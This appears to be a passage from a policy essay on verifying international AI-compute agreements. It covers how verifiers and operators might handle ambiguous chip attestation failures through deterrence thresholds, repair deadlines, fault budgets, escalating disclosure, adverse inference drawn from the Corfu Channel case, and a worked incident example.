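If the parties required proof of intent, the verifier would have to accept nearly every excuse, since laboratory tests seldom establish a motive. If they instead treated every unexplained signal as a violation, a fleet of 100,000 chips could produce hundreds of violations a month without any tampering. Operators would know that the verifier would not end the agreement over one dead GPU, so the threat of ending it would soon stop deterring them. A verifier that wanted to leave the agreement could also cite any failed check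 as its reason.

The penalty also has to account for what a cheater keeps. Under the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, a caught cheater learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker alternative, in which a caught cheater keeps what it learned, to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An operator caught after a training run still has the model, and nobody can prove that it has deleted every copy.

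### Responding when nobody may have cheated

Economists have studied what partners can do when they never learn the cause of a bad signal. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members promise to limit their output but cannot see one another's sales. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member secretly sells more and when customers buy less. The members agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel. After a fixed time, they return to the agreed limits.

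If the members have chosen the trigger well, none of them ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and they all know it. They still have to fight these price wars, because they stay honest only if a low price costs them something whatever its cause. If they called off a price war because demand was weak, each member could secretly sell more and expect the others to blame weak demand again.

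George Downs and David Rocke applied similar reasoning to arms control around 1990. A state can observe its rival's weapons programme only imperfectly. If it responds to every apparent violation with a build-up, it will sometimes start an arms race by mistake, but if it never responds, it encourages cheating.

For an AI agreement, let *q* be the chance that the verifier responds in a month when the operator is cheating, and *p* the chance that it responds in an honest month. The response costs the operator *L*, and a month of cheating gains it *g*, which it keeps even if the verifier responds. The operator does better by complying when:

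(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *g*

False alarms weaken deterrence, as in Avenhaus's inspection model, so deterrence depends only on the difference between *q* and *p*. The example fleet from the discussion of alarms, with a threshold of 130 alarms a month, shows how much this matters.

| | Independent faults | Clustered faults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a response in an honest month (*p*) | 0.2% | 16% |
| Chance of a response in a month with 50 altered chips (*q*) | 94% | 70% |
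| Smallest response that deters | 1.07 × *g* | 1.85 × *g* |
| Average monthly cost of that response to an honest operator | 0.002 × *g* | 0.30 × *g* |

The response should be only slightly larger than the minimum needed to deter cheating. A response of ten times the gain from cheating would deter it too, but an honest operator with clustered faults would lose 1.6 times that gain every month and would probably leave the agreement. The response should also be temporary. If one bad month ended the agreement permanently, an honest operator with clustered faults would lose it after about six months on average.

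An early collapse of the agreement would be damaging, and fear of one could encourage cheating. Aarne and Petrie model two states that value winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, where the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning. They find that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both states in the agreement. But at that risk the two choices are nearly equal. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, and staying is worth 1. A state that expected an accident to end the agreement anyway would have little reason not to defect.

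Every member of a cartel loses in a price war, so none wants to set one off. But in an AI agreement, if only the operator loses when alarms cross the threshold, a verifier that is also its competitor gains from false alarms. The response should therefore burden the verifier too. For example, the verifier could pay for the extra inspectors or take some of its own chips out of use for the same period.

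Baker and colleagues suggest another proportionate response. The enforcing parties could impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, so that an operator cannot build a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones. A random penalty would be hard to defend to a government that believed itself innocent, so a partial penalty seems more practical.

### Restoring assurance by a deadline

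The most useful rule makes up for the failed mechanism by requiring the operator to replace the chip, let inspectors examine it or take it out of use by a fixed date, whatever caused the signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready, and the same applies to broken ones. If a chip can no longer prove its location, an inspector can look for it in the rack and leave a camera there.

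An operator cannot hand over a chip that has disappeared, so a government could make some chips "go missing" and still plausibly deny cheating. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". They suggest verifiably denying those chips operating licences, so that an honest government could rebuild confidence after a real loss. This works only for chips that need licences. The parties would have to assume that any other missing chips were running at full speed.

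A deadline of a few days may be too slow for AI, as the example of 100,000 unmonitored chips showed. The parties could solve much of this problem by setting the deadline according to the number of chips affected. Suppose that they allow any single incident to leave at most 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP unverified, a fiftieth of the EU's threshold. At an H100's 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour, that is about 55,600 chip-hours:

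deadline in hours = 55,600 / number of chips affected

| Chips affected | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 days |
| 400 | 5.8 days |
| 1,000 | 56 hours |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes |

For small incidents, the parties could set a deadline of at most eight days, as the US rules for truck logs do. For the largest incidents, no inspector could arrive in time, so the chips would have to stop until someone checked them. Baker and colleagues include such precautionary pauses among their options for extreme cases and warn of the high economic cost. At $2 an hour per H100, a price they use in another calculation, stopping 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day.

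Faster monitoring would not remove the need for a pause. Baker and colleagues estimate that most mechanisms can detect a violation *X* times faster for about *X* times the cost, but the extra speed has little value if clarification and political deliberation then take days. Governments would therefore have to agree on the pause in advance, so that it would not require a meeting.

An honest operator could avoid most pauses by installing a second, independent monitor to keep verifying the use of its chips while the first was out of order. The operator should be able to keep its chips running under this backup if the fault seems to lie in the verifier's equipment or list of reference values. Otherwise the verifier could shut down a competitor's data centre by leaving one firmware version off the list.

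### A fault budget for each side

A deadline limits future cheating but does not account for what the chips computed before it. A fault budget can cover that period. The parties should measure the budget in unverified chip-hours, because counting signals would treat one chip silent for an hour the same as 1,000 chips silent for a week. A budget of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would equal about 278,000 chip-hours.

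An honest fleet could stay within this budget. If a fleet of 100,000 chips has 1,000 breakdowns a month and 5% of them stay unexplained, it has 600 unexplained breakdowns a year. If each leaves one chip unverified for eight days, they use about 115,000 chip-hours, which leaves room for two large incidents at the limit of 55,600 chip-hours each. If repairs took 30 days instead, the same breakdowns would use 432,000 chip-hours. The budget depends on the repair deadline, so the parties have to negotiate the two together.

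An operator that exceeded its budget of unexplained signals would face a limited response, such as twice as many inspections for six months. A signal would stop counting once its cause was found, which would give the operator a reason to help find it. For example, an honest operator that received a defective lot of 1,500 chips could recover its budget once other customers reported the same defect.

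An operator could use its full budget every year for work that the agreement forbids, but it would need ten years to reach the EU's threshold, provided that it could not carry unused hours forward. If inspectors drew a random sample of the chips counted against the budget and found proof of tampering, the operator would have committed a violation even if it had used only 1% of its allowance.

The objection is stronger when operators cooperate. Ten companies, each with its own budget, could together reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, so the parties should set one budget for each state. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can train a model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three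 years a fixed budget would achieve what takes eight times as much compute today. The parties would have to lower the budget on a schedule, and honest operators would have to become more reliable at the same pace.

The verifier also needs a budget, because it could deliberately cause disagreements between the clusters in Cankaya's sealed facility, and each disagreement leaks one bit about the operator's data. Twenty disagreements a year could reveal up to 20 bits, which is far too little to copy a model but enough to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about one. If nobody knows which side caused a disagreement, the parties could count it against both budgets. A verifier that used up its budget would have to let a third party examine its equipment before it made any more checks.

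### Escalating disclosure

Some signals call for more information from the operator as well as a repair. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in increasing order of severity. The verifier first asks for clarification, and they recommend a permanent consultative commission for this, like those in arms control. The verifier can then investigate the suspicious site more intensively by sampling more chips or assigning more analysts.

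If doubts remain, the operator reveals more than the agreement normally requires. Compliance tests would usually return only "yes" or "no". Baker and colleagues would let the operator agree to longer answers, though a few kilobytes could expose an algorithm or some training data. People could also inspect the operator's declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees who know the work. In the most intrusive case, the verifier's staff would read the operator's code, which would end its confidentiality.

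Each step of an investigation makes a covert cheater more likely to be caught, so the cheater will want to end it early with a plausible explanation. The verifier should therefore accept an explanation only if a test supports it, even when it sounds ordinary. An honest operator could have to reveal trade secrets because of a faulty memory cell. The parties can reduce this risk by finishing their questions about the hardware before they ask about the work that ran on it.

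A verifier that wants secrets could cause faults to justify each further step of disclosure. To prevent this, it should have to state in writing which question the previous step left open and why the next would answer it. A neutral member of the commission should approve any step that exposes code or data. The operator should also be able to end the disclosure at any point by taking the chips out of use and accepting the full charge to its budget. A cheater could do this too, but it would lose the chips and be charged for the largest violation they could have committed.

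States may still refuse inspections, since access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses. A government that runs intelligence work on the same chips may turn inspectors away even if it has not cheated. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off between verification and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make such refusals less common.

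Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The procedural rule is better for ambiguous cases, because the verifier doesn't have to claim to know what the state is hiding. It should cover only refusals of steps that the parties agreed on. Aarne and Petrie stress that the user of a chip could always decline a demand for verification, for example because it was illegal.

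If a state refused both to admit inspectors and to take the chips out of use, the other side could suspend its own obligations for the same number of chips, which would at least keep the dispute in proportion. No clause can force a nuclear power to admit inspectors, so the agreement will end if a state would rather lose it than let them in.

### Lost evidence and the Corfu Channel case

An operator can obstruct an investigation without refusing any request if a crucial record is missing. The parties could agree to draw an adverse inference, an assumption that the missing evidence would have counted against the side that should have kept it. The leading judgment on evidence that only one state controls is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

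On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, let two Yugoslav warships lay them, or at least known about them. The International Court of Justice found no proof of who had laid the mines and held that a charge as grave as collusion required more certainty than Britain had offered. It also held that a state does not become responsible, or have to prove its innocence, merely because something unlawful happened in territory it controls.

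But the Court added two principles that helped Britain. A state in Albania's position cannot answer a request for an explanation just by claiming ignorance. Because exclusive control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

The Court concluded from strong circumstantial evidence that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible, although nobody had established who laid them. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the British navy found the minefield, Albania protested against the minesweeping but not the mines, and it ordered no inquiry. The Court sent neutral naval experts to the site, where observers on the coast saw and heard a test boat with its lights out on a moonless night. The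 experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in those waters and had passed within about 500 metres of the shore.

An operator has exclusive control over its data centre, as Albania had over its waters in the Corfu Channel case, so a verifier could argue for the freedom the International Court of Justice gave Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. But the judgment does not settle what follows from a lost record, because the Court drew its inference from Albania's control and conduct, not from missing documents. When Britain withheld naval orders that the Court had requested, citing secrecy, the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events supported. If the parties to an AI agreement want an automatic inference from a lost record, they will have to write it into the text.

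Aumann and Lindell give a useful argument for treating an unexplained halt as possible cheating. Under their basic definitions, a party that stops in the middle of a computation may count as a cheater, even though an honest party's computer can crash. They argue that an honest party can save its data to disk before each message and resume after a restart, so an irreversible crash at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. They also define a variant in which an honest party's halt never counts as cheating, but warn that it may require too many resources.

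Operators of AI chips can likewise keep two copies of their logs in different buildings. The parties could limit the inference to records that the agreement required the operator to keep in duplicate and that no one else could have kept. The operator could rebut the inference with other evidence, such as proof that a known defect had destroyed both copies. There should be no inference if the verifier had access to the records when they disappeared, because the verifier could otherwise trigger the inference by destroying them.

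The inference should also affect only how much undeclared work the verifier counts, not whether it finds that the operator tampered. If a log is missing for nine hours, the verifier may assume that the chips did undeclared work at full speed for that time and count it against the fault budget, but it may not assume that somebody destroyed the log on purpose. An honest operator with a failed disk then loses part of its allowance, and a cheater gains nothing by deleting a record that would have shown less undeclared work than the verifier assumes.

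### Costs, suppliers and the finding of "unresolved"

If the operator paid for everything, the verifier would have no reason to limit its requests, and the operator would resent each false alarm. One reasonable split is for the operator to pay for repairs and replacements and for both sides to share the cost of laboratory work. If the investigation finds a cause, the responsible party would reimburse the others. Payment alone would not deter a cheater, since a few laboratory bills are cheap compared with a frontier model.

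Suppliers would usually not be parties to the agreement, so each state would have to bind its own chipmakers by national law. These laws should require suppliers to publish reference values before they release new firmware, report known defects to all parties at the same time, and keep production records for as long as a case can be reopened. Aarne and Petrie would also give independent researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. Finding flaws early would leave fewer unexplained signals to investigate later.

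Somebody also has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. A panel with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair could establish the facts, as the naval experts did for the Court in the Corfu Channel case, and leave the political response to governments. Without the chair, every important vote would probably end in a tie. The panel would also need a deadline, and sixty days would be enough for most laboratory work. The Corfu judgment came almost two and a half years after the explosions, and an AI operator could replace its whole fleet of chips in that time.

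Other states will support a response only if they can check that something went wrong. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in the basic covert model, honest parties who detect cheating cannot prove it to a judge. It proposes a protocol that gives them a certificate they can publish without revealing their own data, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Signed attestation reports and log entries could provide similar evidence for chips without exposing the operator's models. The panel could publish them and keep the laboratory images confidential.

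The panel should be able to return a third finding, "unresolved", because a choice between only "technical error" and "violation" would put its members under pressure to claim more than they knew. An unresolved finding would accuse nobody. It would record the signal, the tests, the causes that the tests excluded and those that remained possible. The panel could issue it only after the operator had restored assurance, and the charge to the budget would stand, so a cheater could not escape all consequences by making a case too confusing to solve. The panel could reopen the case if new evidence appeared.

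### One cluster of failed attestations, from alarm to closure

Suppose two states combine the deadline, both fault budgets, escalating disclosure and the limited adverse inference, and every chip attests once a day. At 03:00 on a Tuesday, 400 H100s in 50 servers send reports with valid signatures but wrong measurements. All 400 passed on Monday. Both governments receive the reports. The verifier repeats the challenge within minutes and gets the same result.

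Nobody can confirm how the chips were used after their last good report, at 03:00 on Monday, so the countdown starts then. At full speed, 400 chips would reach the limit for a single incident in 139 hours, so the deadline is 22:00 on Saturday.

By 11:00 on Tuesday, the operator has signed a declaration that a firmware update stopped halfway on Monday evening and left the chips with a mixture of old and new components. Nvidia signed each component, but the combination is not on the list of reference values, which would explain the mismatch. However, one of the old components has a known security flaw, so somebody might have installed it deliberately to gain control of the chips.

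The operator copies the firmware from all 400 chips and gives the verifier a hash of each copy. At 23:00, the operator switches the chips off in front of a camera, which stops further deductions from the operator's budget. The two sides jointly pick eight chips at random and seal them for the laboratory. On Wednesday, technicians reload the approved firmware on the other 392 while an inspector watches. By Thursday evening, these chips and eight replacements have passed attestation, two days before the deadline.

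The verifier asks for the log of the server that distributed the update. The operator kept only one copy, and the disk has failed. The agreement required two copies, so the adverse inference applies to the nine hours between the start of the update and the alarm. For the 15 hours before that, power readings and network records match the declared work. The panel charges the operator for the nine hours without a log and the 20 hours between the alarm and the shutdown:

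400 chips × 29 hours = 11,600 chip-hours, or about 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

This is about 4% of the annual budget. Even if the operator staged the fault, it gained compute equal to at most 0.4% of the EU's threshold.

The verifier now moves to a focused investigation and reruns double the usual number of calculations from those servers' work over the past month. The results match the logs. The verifier then asks to read the project's code, but the neutral chair refuses because the code would not answer the open question, which is about the firmware.

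The laboratory finds no damage in the eight sealed chips. It interrupts the same update 200 times on reference chips and never produces the mixture. By the usual rule of thumb, an interrupted update could still produce it up to 1.5% of the time. A fault in the operator's update server could also have affected all 400 chips at once. Nvidia reports no similar cases from other customers.

On day 60, the panel declares the case "unresolved". It rules out physical tampering with the eight chips, as far as the laboratory could tell, but not a fault in the update server or a deliberate downgrade. The operator pays for the replacement chips, and the two sides split the laboratory bill. Inspectors will visit the 50 servers twice as often for six months, at the verifier's expense, and the eight chips will stay under seal for two years.

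If an unconnected operator later reports the same mixture after an interrupted update, the panel will reopen the case and probably attribute it to a defect. The 11,600 chip-hours would then return to the budget, except for the 3,600 deducted because the first operator's log is missing. If the mixture reappears at the first operator, on servers running the same project, the next case will begin with a focused investigation.
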